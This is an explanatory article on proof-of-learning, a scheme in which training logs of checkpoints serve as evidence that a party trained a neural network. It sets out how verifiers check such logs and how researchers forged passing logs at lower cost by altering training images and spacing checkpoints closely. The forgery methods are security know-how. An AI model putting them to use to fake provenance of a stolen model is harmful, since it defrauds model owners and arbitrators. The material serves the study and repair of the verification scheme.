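# Spoofing attacks on proof-of-learning: how training logs were forged and what the repairs achieved

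## How a training log is meant to prove that training took place

Proof-of-learning (PoL) lets the party that trained a neural network, the prover, offer evidence that it did the computation. The prover keeps a log of the network's intermediate states and of the data that led from each state to the next. A second party, the verifier, re-runs parts of the log and checks whether the same states come out. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced the method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues produced logs that passed the check but took less computation than training, which they described in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021).

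Proof-of-learning was inspired by proof-of-work, best known from Bitcoin, in which a computer solves a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but little to check. The solution shows that somebody did the computation, which usually has no other purpose. Training a network already takes a lot of computation, so Jia and colleagues hoped to get the evidence as a by-product of work that people do anyway. The need for such evidence has outlasted the original scheme. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still reported that a developer had no way to prove it had done the computation a given model requires.

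Proof-of-learning was designed with two uses in mind. The first is settling disputes over stolen models, in which somebody copies a company's network, through an insider or a break-in, and both parties claim to own it. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a blog post the designers wrote for a wider audience, compares owning a model to owning a car. The car's owner is whoever spent the money to acquire it, and by analogy the model's owner is whoever spent the computation. The verifier would be a court or some other trusted arbitrator. The second use is outsourced training, in which a model's owner spreads the work over strangers' machines, some of which may fail or be made to return wrong results on purpose. Here the worker is the prover and the model's owner is the verifier.

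A training log does not protect against one common kind of theft, in which an attacker sends a model many queries, collects the answers, and trains an imitation on them. The attacker really did train the imitation and can log the run honestly. Jia and colleagues concede that their method cannot connect such an imitation to its original.

### Training in small steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Most of the measurements in this episode come from ResNet-20, a small image-classifying network with about 270,000 weights. Its training data is CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, sorted into ten classes such as cats and trucks.

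Training starts from random weights, drawn from a known distribution. At each step the program takes a small random batch of examples, 128 pictures in this case, and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct labels. It then computes the gradient of the loss, ∇L, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up. Finally it moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

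W_i = W_{i-1} − η∇L

W_i stands for all the weights after step i, and η is the learning rate, a small number that scales each step. The procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because the examples in each batch are chosen at random. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With 50,000 pictures in batches of 128, an epoch has 390 steps, and the standard run lasts 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps.

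A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. People who train networks already save checkpoints, commonly once per epoch, so that they can resume after a crash or go back to the best version. PoL builds on this habit by requiring the prover only to record more, without changing the training procedure.

A training log is informative because anyone can repeat a single step. Given the weights before a step, the batch and the learning rate, a verifier can compute the weights after it by running only that step. But only the party that ran the training should have the intermediate weights.

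### What goes into the log

Jia and colleagues define a proof as a tuple of four ordered lists, (W, I, H, A), with entries for the steps of training.

W holds the weights. The prover saves them every k steps, where k is the checkpoint interval, and leaves the entries in between empty. I holds the indices of the examples in each batch, so that the verifier can feed in the same examples in the same order. H holds signatures of those examples, which are short cryptographic fingerprints that won't match if someone later alters the data. A holds auxiliary information, most importantly the hyperparameters, which are settings a person chooses before or during training, such as the learning rate and the type of optimizer.

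The fingerprints matter most when the training data is private. A prover can publish only the fingerprints with the log and hand over the actual examples if a dispute arises, which the designers call lazy verification. Without the fingerprints, a dishonest prover could submit a meaningless sequence of weights and look for data to fit it afterwards. To stop others from copying the log, the prover encrypts it so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. The timestamp is meant to establish who had the model first.

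Checkpoints take up nearly all the space in a training log. For ResNet-20, one set of weights at ordinary precision takes about a megabyte. Saving the weights at every step of the standard run would take about 84 gigabytes. Saving them once per epoch takes slightly more than 200 megabytes, which is no more than many people would store anyway. Halving the precision of the saved numbers halves these figures.

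### The verifier's procedure

Verification starts with the first checkpoint. If the prover says that training began from random weights, the verifier must check that it did. Otherwise, a thief could easily take stolen weights, train them for a few more steps, log those steps honestly, and claim that the stolen weights were the random starting point.

The verifier uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test, to check whether the starting weights were drawn at random from the distribution the prover claims. For each layer, it compares the share of weights below every value with the share the claimed distribution predicts. The largest gap yields a p-value, the probability that a genuine random draw would show a gap at least as large. The verifier rejects the log if any layer's p-value falls below a chosen level, which was 0.01 in the experiments. The prover must also pick its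 starting distribution from a public list of well-known ones, so it cannot invent one to fit the weights it has.

The test is sensitive to even a few steps of training. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the early steps of honest runs, ResNet-20 failed after seven steps on average, when it classified 10.5 percent of the pictures correctly, against 10 percent for guessing. A larger network, ResNet-50, trained on the harder CIFAR-100 collection, failed after a single step. The test can also reject honest provers. ResNet-20 has twenty layers of weights, and twenty independent tests at the 0.01 level would reject almost one honest prover in five (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18) unless the verifier corrects for the number of tests. Jia and colleagues mention such a correction only for layers whose starting weights depend on one another.

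Many real models start from weights that someone else trained. The prover must then also supply valid logs for those weights and for any earlier models they came from, back to a random initialization. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. The probabilities of passing multiply along the chain, so a small chance of wrongly rejecting each honest log becomes a large chance of wrongly rejecting a long chain.

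Next the verifier decides which parts of the log to re-run, since repeating everything would take as much computation as the original training. It measures the distance between the weights at each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, which requires only subtraction. It then ranks these updates by size within each epoch and selects the Q largest, a method called top-Q selection. Jia and colleagues give two reasons for checking the largest updates. Honest updates tend to be small, because training with big steps overshoots. A forger who wants to save work, meanwhile, has to link the stolen weights to a starting point that takes little computation to produce, and they expected this to leave a large jump somewhere in the log. Random checks would probably miss a single jump among thousands of updates, whereas ranking by size puts it at the top. From their own trials, they concluded that checking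 the top one or two updates per epoch was enough.

For each selected update, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, fetches the batches listed in the log, checks the data against its fingerprints, and performs the k steps. This produces the verifier's own version of the later checkpoint, W'_{t+k}. The distance between it and the logged checkpoint, W_{t+k}, is the reproduction error. The verifier rejects the log if this error exceeds a threshold δ for any selected update, and otherwise accepts it.

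The amount of computation the verifier saves depends on k as much as on Q. Re-running each update takes k steps, so the verifier performs Q × k of the 390 steps in each epoch of the standard ResNet-20 run.

| Checkpoint interval k | Updates re-run per epoch, Q | Checkpoints in the log | Training steps re-run | Share of the original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 78,000 | 200 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 780 | 20,000 | 26% |
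| 100 | 2 | 780 | 40,000 | 51% |
| 100 | 3 | 780 | 60,000 | 77% |
| 390 | 1 | 200 | 78,000 | 100% |

Saving one checkpoint per epoch, as in the last row, requires no extra storage from the prover, but it leaves only one update per epoch to check, and checking it means re-running the whole epoch. Reducing the computation needed for each check requires more frequent checkpoints and therefore a larger log. The designers' released code, *Proof-of-Learning*, defaults to the middle of the table, with k = 100 and Q = 2.

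The same numbers determine how much private data the verifier sees. If each example has a Qk/390 chance of being needed in a given epoch, the prover must reveal an expected share of 1 − (1 − Qk/390)^200 of the dataset over 200 epochs. With Q = 1, that is about 40 percent of the dataset when k = 1 and practically all of it when k = 100.

### Why the check needs a tolerance

δ must be above zero because real hardware may not reproduce a training step exactly, even when the verifier starts from the same weights and uses the same batches. Graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training, add up long lists of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run. They round as they go, so a different order gives a slightly different sum. This slightly changes the weights, and the discrepancy grows as later steps start from them.

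To judge whether a discrepancy is large, Jia and colleagues compare it with the reference distance, d_ref. This is the average distance between two models with the same architecture and dataset, trained independently with different starting weights and batch orders. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 they measured 71.43 in the l2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences). *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later reported 71.47, and a length of about 55.5 for the trained weights taken as one long vector. Two independently trained models are thus farther from each other than either is from zero, though they may classify pictures equally well. Dividing a reproduction error by d_ref gives a normalized error, on which 1 means "as different as an independently trained model".

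To test whether a whole run could be repeated, the designers fixed everything they could, including the starting weights, the order of the batches and the training recipe, and re-ran all 78,000 steps in one go. The final weights differed from the original ones by a normalized error of 0.955, almost as much as an unrelated model's would have. Switching the software to its deterministic mode, which removes some sources of variation, reduced the error to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. For ResNet-50, deterministic mode did not reduce the error.

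Restarting from a logged checkpoint at every step kept the largest normalized error to about 0.001, or roughly 0.07 in absolute terms. The drift does not build up because each comparison begins from the prover's own weights. This contrast is why PoL checks a run in pieces. A verifier with only the starting and final weights could not tell an honest prover from a dishonest one by repeating the run.

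Between these extremes the error rises with k. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the scheme, they measured an honest error of 0.033 for ResNet-20 at k = 100, which may be too low. *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (2022), a reply by a group that included several of the scheme's designers, reported that Zhang's honest errors were about ten times smaller than the group's own. The group had created the log on one machine and checked it on another, and could get errors as low as Zhang's only by using the same machine for both.

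The rule for the threshold follows from these quantities. It has to lie above the largest error that an honest log produces and below the distance between unrelated models:

max ε(t) < δ < d_ref

where ε(t) is the reproduction error of the update that starts at step t. If δ is too low, honest provers with slightly different hardware fail. If it is too high, the verifier accepts weights that the logged training step did not produce. With k = 1 there is an enormous amount of room between the two limits, from 0.07 to 71, and the designers' advice on where to settle varies. The paper suggests the average size of a few gradient updates, and adds that the law might prescribe an acceptable range. The blog post has δ at two orders of magnitude below d_ref, which would be about 0.7 for this network. The released code has a default of 10 in the l2 norm, about a seventh of d_ref. None of these derives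 δ from what a forger could do with the slack, and each gives a single value for the entire run.

A tolerance was needed because of the limits of the methods available in 2021. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* has since replicated training exactly across three types of Nvidia graphics processor, for ResNet-50 and the language model GPT-2, by computing at higher than the target precision and controlling the rounding.

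### What the attacker has, and what the scheme requires

Jia and colleagues define security against a well-informed attacker, who has the final weights and knows the architecture, loss function, optimizer and other hyperparameters. The attacker also has the complete training dataset and may modify it, which later proved important. The attacker does not have the owner's sources of randomness: the starting weights, the assignment of examples to batches, the seeds of the random number generators and the noise of the owner's hardware. The attacker also lacks the owner's intermediate checkpoints, since anyone who had them could simply submit them. Fang and colleagues later made explicit that the attacker should also be assumed to know δ, Q and the rule for selecting updates. The verifier is assumed to be honest.

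A spoof is a log that passes verification and cost its maker less than honest training. Somebody who steals a model and then trains it all over again at full cost has gained nothing from the theft, so the scheme does not count that as a failure. Jia and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an attacker might try to do better:

- In retraining-based spoofing, the attacker tries to recreate the owner's log exactly, checkpoint for checkpoint.
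- In stochastic spoofing, the attacker looks for another route to the stolen weights. Every step in the log is a real training step, but the path differs from the owner's and costs less.
- A structurally correct spoof has the right form and ends at the stolen weights, yet contains at least one step that training could not have produced. It succeeds if the verifier fails to notice.
- In distillation-based spoofing, the attacker changes the stolen model slightly, keeps its performance, and produces a valid log for the altered version.

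The measurements above practically rule out the first kind of spoof, which requires repeating the owner's run exactly. The owner cannot do this over 78,000 steps even with every seed and batch, so an attacker without them has practically no chance. Stochastic and structurally correct spoofs are harder to rule out. A stochastic spoof would pass even if the verifier re-ran every step on perfect hardware, because the only false thing in it is the implied account of how the attacker got the model. A structurally correct spoof depends on the verifier's shortcuts, which are to accept differences up to the tolerance δ and to re-run only some of the updates.

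Two requirements on cost sum up what the scheme has to deliver. Let C_T be the cost of training, C_V the cost of verification and C_A the cost of any strategy an attacker might use other than honest training. Costs include storage as well as computation, and since training involves chance, the requirements concern expected values:

E[C_V] ≤ E[C_T]

E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A]

Checking a training log must take no more computation than training, and forging one must take at least as much as training. The first requirement is easy to confirm for given values of k and Q, as the table shows. Counting steps cannot establish the second, because it has to hold for all four kinds of spoof and for every method of making them, including methods that nobody has thought of yet.

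## Why the designers expected forging to cost as much as training

Jia and colleagues supported the second cost requirement with two theorems, several experiments and a conjecture. They used the theorems, which concern entropy (a measure of how unpredictable a random process is), to explain why nobody can copy the owner's log exactly. Their argument that making a different log would take as much work as training relies almost entirely on the experiments and the conjecture.

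### What the entropy theorem rules out

The theorem treats each training step as the usual calculation plus a small random disturbance:

W_{t+1} = W_t − η∇L + z_t

Here z_t is the noise that hardware and low-level software add at step t. Jia and colleagues assume that the noise is independent across steps and always has the same distribution, and they hold the batches fixed. The entropy of the next weights, given the current ones, is then the entropy of the noise, H(z_0). Every step adds the same amount, so the entropy of a run grows in proportion to its length.

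Entropy is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so when entropy grows linearly, the number of paths grows exponentially. If the noise contributed only one bit per step, as much as a coin toss, a run of 78,000 steps would have 2^78,000 equally likely paths, too many for even the owner to retrace the original one.

This result is proved, but only under rough assumptions. Zhang and colleagues later observed that reproduction errors are usually larger early in training than late, which does not fit the assumption that noise stays constant. Jia and colleagues also note that random number generators that depend only on a seed could eliminate most of the noise, and they welcome this because it would make logs easier to check. But if better engineering removed all the noise, H(z_0) would be zero and the number of paths would stop growing. The owner's log would then be safe from copying only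 as long as the starting weights, batch order and seeds stayed secret.

The theorem also gives little information about how hard it is to make a different log, because a log can be hard to guess without taking much computation to produce. For example, anyone can produce a sequence of 78,000 coin tosses by tossing a coin, even though nobody could guess a particular sequence. A thief needs only some path that ends at the stolen weights. The theorem is about how many paths lead away from a starting point, and it does not show how many of them reach a given end or how much computation it takes to find one.

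Nobody knows whether having a model's final weights makes it easier to find another training run that ends at them. *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the first version of *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, classed this as an open problem in learning theory but reported some evidence that finding such a run is hard. Fang and colleagues took single training steps on individual pictures, starting either from random weights or from a model trained for 200 epochs to imitate the stolen one. No picture moved the weights closer to the stolen model. That makes it unlikely that a thief could reach the stolen weights by reordering the training data, but it does not settle the matter. The steps may all point slightly towards the stolen model but mostly in other directions that differ from picture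 to picture, and averaging over a batch would partly cancel those differences.

### Running training backwards

Jia and colleagues sorted the possible attacks by direction. A forger can start from random weights and try to steer forwards to the stolen model, or start from the stolen model and reconstruct the earlier checkpoints one by one. Going backwards means finding, for known weights W_t, the weights W_{t-1} from which one training step leads to W_t:

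W_{t-1} − W_t − η∇L(W_{t-1}) = 0

This equation is the training step rearranged. The attacker cannot solve it by subtraction alone, because the gradient has to be computed at the unknown W_{t-1}. The attacker needs a root finder, a program that guesses a solution, computes how far the left-hand side is from zero, and improves the guess. The attacker can use any batches, not just the owner's, and repeats the procedure until the weights could pass for a random initialization.

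Inverting a training step takes at least one gradient computation, because even a correct first guess has to be checked, and that is about as much work as the training step itself. Going back T steps therefore takes at least as much computation as going forward T steps. Jia and colleagues compared three root finders on a very small model and chose the one that converged fastest, but inversion with it still took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training.

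Going backwards does not inherently require that tenfold increase in computation. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, reversed a common variant of gradient descent called momentum, in which each step carries on part of the previous movement. If the final weights and the final movement are known, subtraction gives the previous weights, and one gradient per step is enough. But this works only in exact arithmetic. On a real computer, each step back divides the movement by the momentum factor, say 0.9, and enlarges the rounding errors by the same proportion, so after 50 steps they have grown almost 200-fold. Maclaurin and colleagues avoided this by saving, during training, the digits that rounding would discard, which a thief would not have.

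Each step back requires at least one gradient, but an attacker could still save work by using a higher learning rate to take fewer, larger steps. Jia and colleagues had no theoretical argument ruling this out, so they tested it. They trained LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, for five epochs and then went back 50 steps. They repeated the experiment 35 times. At learning rates above 10^-4, the reproduction error grew quickly after a few steps and the reconstructed log was no longer valid.

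A result from optimization theory may explain why small learning rates worked better. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves that, for a smooth loss and a learning rate η below 1/L, every point has exactly one predecessor, where L is a bound on how fast the gradient can change from one place to another. If two different points x and y both led to W_t, the distance between them would be η times the size of the difference between their gradients, which is at most ηL times the distance between x and y. This is impossible when ηL is below 1. When η is above 1/L, the guarantee disappears, and a point may have several predecessors or none.

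The second theorem holds that running training backwards has at least as much entropy as running it forwards, and strictly more only if several earlier states could have led to the same later one. Jia and colleagues suspected that this is true of deep networks, because their inversion results varied widely, but they left the proof to future work. With a smooth loss, a fixed batch and a small enough learning rate, a state cannot have more than one predecessor. Their argument about cost does not depend on states having several predecessors.

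They also took the two ResNets back 50 steps. The normalized reproduction error was 0.048 for ResNet-20 and 0.016 for ResNet-50, whereas honest single steps of ResNet-20 gave about 0.001. Whether an error of 0.048 exposes a forger depends on the threshold δ. That error is about 3.4 in absolute terms, which is between the blog post's threshold of about 0.7 and the released code's default of 10, though that default is for checkpoints 100 steps apart.

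The initialization test gave clearer evidence. Jia and colleagues trained each ResNet for only 50 steps, ran them backwards, and tested whether the recovered starting weights looked random. For ResNet-50, even the average p-value was below 10^-12. For ResNet-20, the average was 0.044, which is above the 0.01 cut-off, but the lowest was about 10^-28, and a single failing layer is enough for rejection. An attacker might try to steer the backward run towards weights that look random. Jia and colleagues dismissed this possibility by citing their arguments against steering forwards, but reported no experiment on it.

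For the backward case, the designers conjectured (Conjecture 1) that inverting a training run with numerical root finders always takes at least as much computation as training the same model. They knew of no way to prove this. The conjecture is also narrower than the security requirement because it covers only forgers who use root finders.

### Joining two real logs

Splicing was the forward attack that Jia and colleagues tested most directly. The thief trains the stolen model for one more epoch, which produces a real log that runs from the stolen weights to a slightly altered model of similar accuracy. This log would fail verification because its first checkpoint is a trained model rather than a random one, so the thief briefly trains a second model from random weights and puts that log in front. Every step in the combined log is real except the jump from the second model to the stolen one.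 The forgery can take little more computation than one of the 200 epochs in the original training.

Jia and colleagues built such logs with a checkpoint at every step and varied how long the second model trained. The jump was always about as large as d_ref, the distance between independently trained models, and much larger than any honest update. Training the second model longer did not shrink the jump, because its weights were unrelated to the stolen ones.

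A verifier who re-runs only the largest update in each epoch is therefore certain to check the jump, using 200 steps of computation over the whole log. A verifier who re-runs one random update per epoch does the same amount of computation but has only a 1/390 chance (about 0.3 percent) of finding the jump. The experiment is strong evidence for top-Q selection against a forger who leaves one large jump and does nothing to hide it.

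The thief might instead avoid the jump by steering the second model towards the stolen weights, for example by adding the distance from them to the loss. Jia and colleagues pointed out that the log would then have to disclose a loss function that contains the final weights before training has reached them. They also argued that the thief could not use gradient methods to find training data that would hide the steering, because the distance between the current weights and the stolen ones does not depend on the data, so its gradient with respect to the data is zero. Gradient-free search took far more computation than training.

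The calculation is correct for the current weights, but the weights after the next update depend on the data. An attacker can therefore use gradients to adjust the data so that the updated weights land closer to a target, and Zhang and colleagues based their forgeries on gradients of this kind.

### The weakness the designers conceded

Under top-Q selection, a forger knows in advance which updates the verifier will re-run. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who knows Q could insert Q very large but legitimate updates into each epoch by training for a few steps with an arbitrarily large learning rate. The verifier would select these, reproduce them successfully and never check the false ones. Jia and colleagues also acknowledged that an attacker who does not know Q could do this, if Q is small enough for the attacker to insert more large updates than the verifier checks. Elsewhere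 in the paper, they suggested that the law could prescribe Q, in which case every attacker would know it.

The designers did not carry out this attack themselves, but Fang and colleagues later did. The designers found that the reproduction error rose considerably when the learning rate reached 1, so a forger's very large updates might themselves fail the check. They proposed three remedies for the attack in a single sentence and tested none of them.

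- **A larger Q.** Each additional check costs the verifier k training steps, but a forger who knows the new Q can answer it with k more steps of real training. The verifier also runs out of room quickly, since with k = 100 an epoch has only three complete intervals to check.
- **Additional random checks.** These work well against a log that consists largely of false updates. If half of them are false and a re-run would expose any of them, ten random checks miss them all about once in a thousand times. Against a single false update, random checks are as weak as they were in the splicing experiment.
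- **Periodic accuracy tests.** Very large updates would probably ruin the model's performance, so a verifier who measured accuracy along the way might notice them. But good accuracy at every checkpoint is not evidence of training. Zhang and colleagues later forged checkpoints whose accuracy rose much as in an honest run, by disturbing the stolen weights strongly at the start of the log and less towards the end.

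### From two kinds of attack to all attacks

Jia and colleagues thought that anyone producing an ordered sequence of weights would realistically have to work either forwards or backwards. Apart from the one attack they conceded, they found none of either kind that took less work than training, and they took this as support for the general requirement. In their paper's abstract, they write that a forger "needs to perform at least as much work" as gradient descent takes. They are more careful in their blog post, where they base their advice on how many updates to check only on "the several spoofing procedures we considered".

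But failed attempts to break a scheme are evidence only about the methods tried. Zhang and colleagues objected that the designers had offered no proof. Fang and colleagues, several of whom had designed the scheme, agreed that such testing can miss strategies nobody considered and "creates an arms race".

The division into two directions was also incomplete. A forger can write down all the checkpoints first and then look for data to connect them, as Zhang and colleagues did, rather than derive each checkpoint from a neighbouring one. Conjecture 1 could be true without increasing the computation this takes, because the forger never has to solve the inverse equation.

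## The first forgery: altered images and closely spaced checkpoints

In August 2021, five months after the designers posted their scheme, Zhang and colleagues posted three attacks on it. They presented the attacks at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy the following year. All three depend on the designers' assumption that an attacker can modify the training data. A forger can choose the checkpoints first, then alter the training images until a re-run of the log comes close enough to each checkpoint for the verifier to accept it.

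The technique comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. To make one, a program computes how the network's loss changes with each pixel and adjusts the pixels in small steps. Zhang and colleagues adjusted pixels in the same way, but to control how an image changes the weights when the network trains on it. They were inspired by a privacy attack in which an eavesdropper intercepts a gradient and recovers the original training image by adjusting a made-up image until it produces the same gradient.

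### Attack I: one long step

In the first attack, the forger starts from random weights and trains honestly for T' − 1 steps. T' is the length of the forged log and much smaller than the 78,000 steps of the real run. For the last step, the forger takes an ordinary batch X and searches for a disturbance R that makes this single step land on the stolen weights, W_T. The search minimizes

‖W_{T'−1} − η∇L(X + R) − W_T‖ + ‖R‖

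The first term is the distance between the weights after the step and the stolen weights, and the second keeps the changes to the image small. The first term contains a gradient, so adjusting the pixels requires a second derivative, which takes considerably more computation than a first derivative.

A perfect solution would be a stochastic spoof, because every step in the log would be a real training step, but the search did not get close to one. On CIFAR-10 the forged log had a normalized error of 0.28 in the l2 norm, against 0.033 for an honest log. An error of 0.28 is about 20 in absolute terms, twice the default threshold in the designers' code. Producing the forged log also took about as long as training (4,591 seconds against 4,607). On CIFAR-100 the error was 0.66 for the forged log and 0.33 for an honest one. Zhang and colleagues call Attack I a strawman and present it mainly as a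 step towards the other two. The revised version of their paper contains these measurements, although Fang and colleagues later wrote that nobody had evaluated the attack. Fang's group also tried to make it work and failed.

Fang and colleagues explain the failure by counting dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000. Altering the image can therefore produce only a tiny subset of the possible updates, which is unlikely to include the one the forger needs. They add that pixels can take only whole values from 0 to 255, whereas weights vary continuously.

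This argument applies to a single picture, but Attack I alters a batch. A batch of 128 pictures has 128 × 3,072 = 393,216 adjustable numbers, more than the 270,000 that have to match, so counting dimensions does not rule out the attack on ResNet-20. The argument is stronger for ResNet-50, which has more than 23 million weights, though a forger who altered all 100 batches between the last two checkpoints would have 39 million numbers to adjust. The forger also only has to land within δ of the target, which makes the whole-number limit on pixels less of an obstacle.

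The size of the step is a more convincing obstacle. When Jia and colleagues joined two unrelated logs, the jump between them was about as long as d_ref, or 71 for ResNet-20. With a learning rate of 0.01, the default in their released code, one step of plain gradient descent covers that distance only if the gradient has a length of about 7,100. The unaltered batches in Zhang's experiments had gradients with an average squared length of 61, or a length of about 8. The forger has to make the gradient almost a thousand times longer and point it in one particular direction while keeping the images ordinary-looking.

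### Attack II: many steps that go nowhere

Attack II avoids long steps. The forger chooses a starting point and divides the straight line from there to the stolen weights into equal intervals, each shorter than δ. The forger uses the division points as checkpoints, then alters the images listed for each interval until training on them hardly moves the weights.

When the verifier loads one of these checkpoints and performs the k steps, the weights barely move. The next checkpoint in the log is less than δ away, so the verifier accepts it. Suppose that δ is 0.7, neighbouring checkpoints are 0.5 apart, and re-running the steps moves the weights by 0.01. The reproduction error is then about 0.5, which is about as large as the update being checked but still below the threshold.

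More exactly, if each step moves the weights by at most γ, the triangle inequality gives

reproduction error ≤ (distance between neighbouring checkpoints) + kγ

The forger controls both terms. Adding checkpoints reduces the first, and altering the images reduces the second.

Making a gradient vanish is much easier than making it match a target. The gradient is usually small when the network already classifies a picture correctly and with confidence, so the forger can adjust the pixels to lower the loss, much as ordinary training adjusts the weights. On CIFAR-10, these changes reduced the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the average squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12. In the examples Zhang and colleagues print, the altered pictures look the same as the originals.

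Under the designers' definitions, Attack II produces a structurally correct spoof. Fang and colleagues classify it that way, although Zhang and colleagues describe all their attacks as stochastic spoofing. Training on the listed images does not lead from one checkpoint to the next, so a verifier with exact arithmetic and no tolerance would reject the log at the first interval.

Top-Q selection does not catch this forgery, because every update in the log passes verification and none is conspicuously large. Zhang and colleagues tested their forgeries with Q = 1 and Q = 3. At k = 100, Q = 3 covers every complete interval in an epoch.

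### A random start that resembles the stolen model

The number of intervals depends on how far the starting point is from the stolen weights, so the forger wants the closest possible start. The starting weights must also pass a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Zhang and colleagues met both requirements by drawing genuinely random values and then choosing which position in the network to assign each one to.

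A network with three weights is enough to show the method. Suppose the stolen weights are (0.9, −0.4, 0.1) and the forger draws the values −0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 from the permitted distribution. In the order of the draw, they give the starting point (−0.5, 0.2, 0.6), which is 1.60 away from the stolen weights. The forger instead assigns the values by rank. The largest value, 0.6, goes where the largest stolen weight is, the middle value goes where the middle one is, and the smallest goes where the smallest is:

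| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Distance to stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| Values in the order drawn | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.60 |
| Values assigned by rank | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

No other arrangement of the three values is closer. If δ were 0.1, the forger would now need four intervals instead of seventeen.

The initialization test depends only on the share of weights below each value, which rearranging the weights does not change. The rearranged start therefore gets the same p-value as the original random draw. The verifier tests each layer separately, so the forger must match weights within each layer, which requires only sorting. This leaves a trace because the starting weights in each layer have exactly the same ranking as the final ones. Training would be very unlikely to preserve this ranking, but the test does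 not compare the starting weights with the final ones.

The trained weights of ResNet-20 have a length of about 55.5, and an unrelated random start would be at least about that far away. A forger starting there would need at least 24 intervals, or 2,400 steps at k = 100, to keep every interval below Zhang's honest error of about 2.4 in absolute terms. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with about 1,000 steps, or ten intervals, so their matched starting point must have been within a distance of roughly 24 of the stolen weights.

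### Attack III: altering a hundred batches together

Attack II alters the batches one by one, because the weights move slightly after each step and the next gradient has to be small at the new position. Attack III ignores this movement. The forger computes the gradients of all k batches at the earlier checkpoint, W_{t−k}, and alters the batches together until their combined update ends close to the next checkpoint:

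W*_t = W_{t−k} − η[∇_1(W_{t−k}) + ∇_2(W_{t−k}) + … + ∇_k(W_{t−k})]

where ∇_i is the gradient for batch i. The verifier still runs the batches in sequence and computes each gradient at the weights the previous step produced, so the result, W'_t, differs from W*_t. The attack works if this difference is small.

Zhang and colleagues derived a limit on it from two quantities. Let α be the greatest length that any of the gradients can have, and β the greatest rate at which a gradient can change as the weights move. Before the verifier reaches batch i, it has taken i − 1 steps, each no longer than ηα, so the weights have moved by at most (i − 1)ηα. The gradient for batch i can then differ from the forger's version by at most β(i − 1)ηα. The verifier multiplies that gradient by η, so batch i adds at most η²αβ(i − 1) to the discrepancy. Adding up the batches gives a total proportional to k². The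 published bound is

‖W'_t − W*_t‖ ≤ η²αβ(k − 1)(k − 2)/2

The sum is actually k(k − 1)/2. Zhang's derivation undercounts the distance moved by one step, so the published formula would give zero for k = 2, even though the verifier computes the second gradient after the weights have moved. At k = 100, the correction raises the sum by only 2 percent, from 4,851 to 4,950.

Zhang and colleagues report averages of 0.03 for α and 0.025 for β. With k = 100 and an assumed learning rate of 0.01, again the default in the designers' code, the published formula gives

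0.01² × 0.03 × 0.025 × 4,851 ≈ 0.0004

This is negligible next to an honest error of about 2.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the result would be a hundred times larger, about 0.04, which is still small.

These figures use average values of α and β, but the proof requires upper limits, which can be far higher. The α of 0.03 also does not fit Zhang's measurements for Attack II, in which the altered batches had gradients with an average squared length of 0.12, or a length of about 0.35, more than ten times as large. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, while the designers' code uses momentum of 0.9, which can make the weights move up to ten times as far. With momentum and the larger α, the bound at a learning rate of 0.01 rises to about 0.4, and it would reach the honest error if β were about six times its reported average. The evidence that Attack III works is therefore mainly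 experimental.

### Which forgeries passed

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the designers' two experiments, with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. They added a third with ResNet-18 on ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, which they reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. The honestly trained models reached 90, 77 and 71 percent accuracy. All the logs had a checkpoint every 100 steps, and they repeated each experiment five times.

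They counted a forgery as successful if its reproduction errors were smaller than the honest log's, rather than fixing a value for the threshold δ. Any threshold that admits the honest prover would then admit the forger too. They required this for four measures of distance at once: the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute differences), the l2 norm, the l∞ norm (the largest single difference) and the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two sets of weights. The forged log also had to be smaller than the honest one and take less time to produce.

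The attack could succeed only if the number of forged steps, T', was large enough to keep the checkpoints close together but small enough that forging took no longer than training.

| Dataset and network | Steps in the honest run | Attack II succeeded with T' between | Attack III succeeded with T' between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000 and 4,000 | 1,000 and 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,300 and 1,700 | 1,500 and 4,000 |
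| Ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500 and 3,000 | 500 and 18,000 |

For Attack II on CIFAR-10, the l∞ norm set the lower limit. In the other three measures, the attack's errors were below the honest errors at every length tested.

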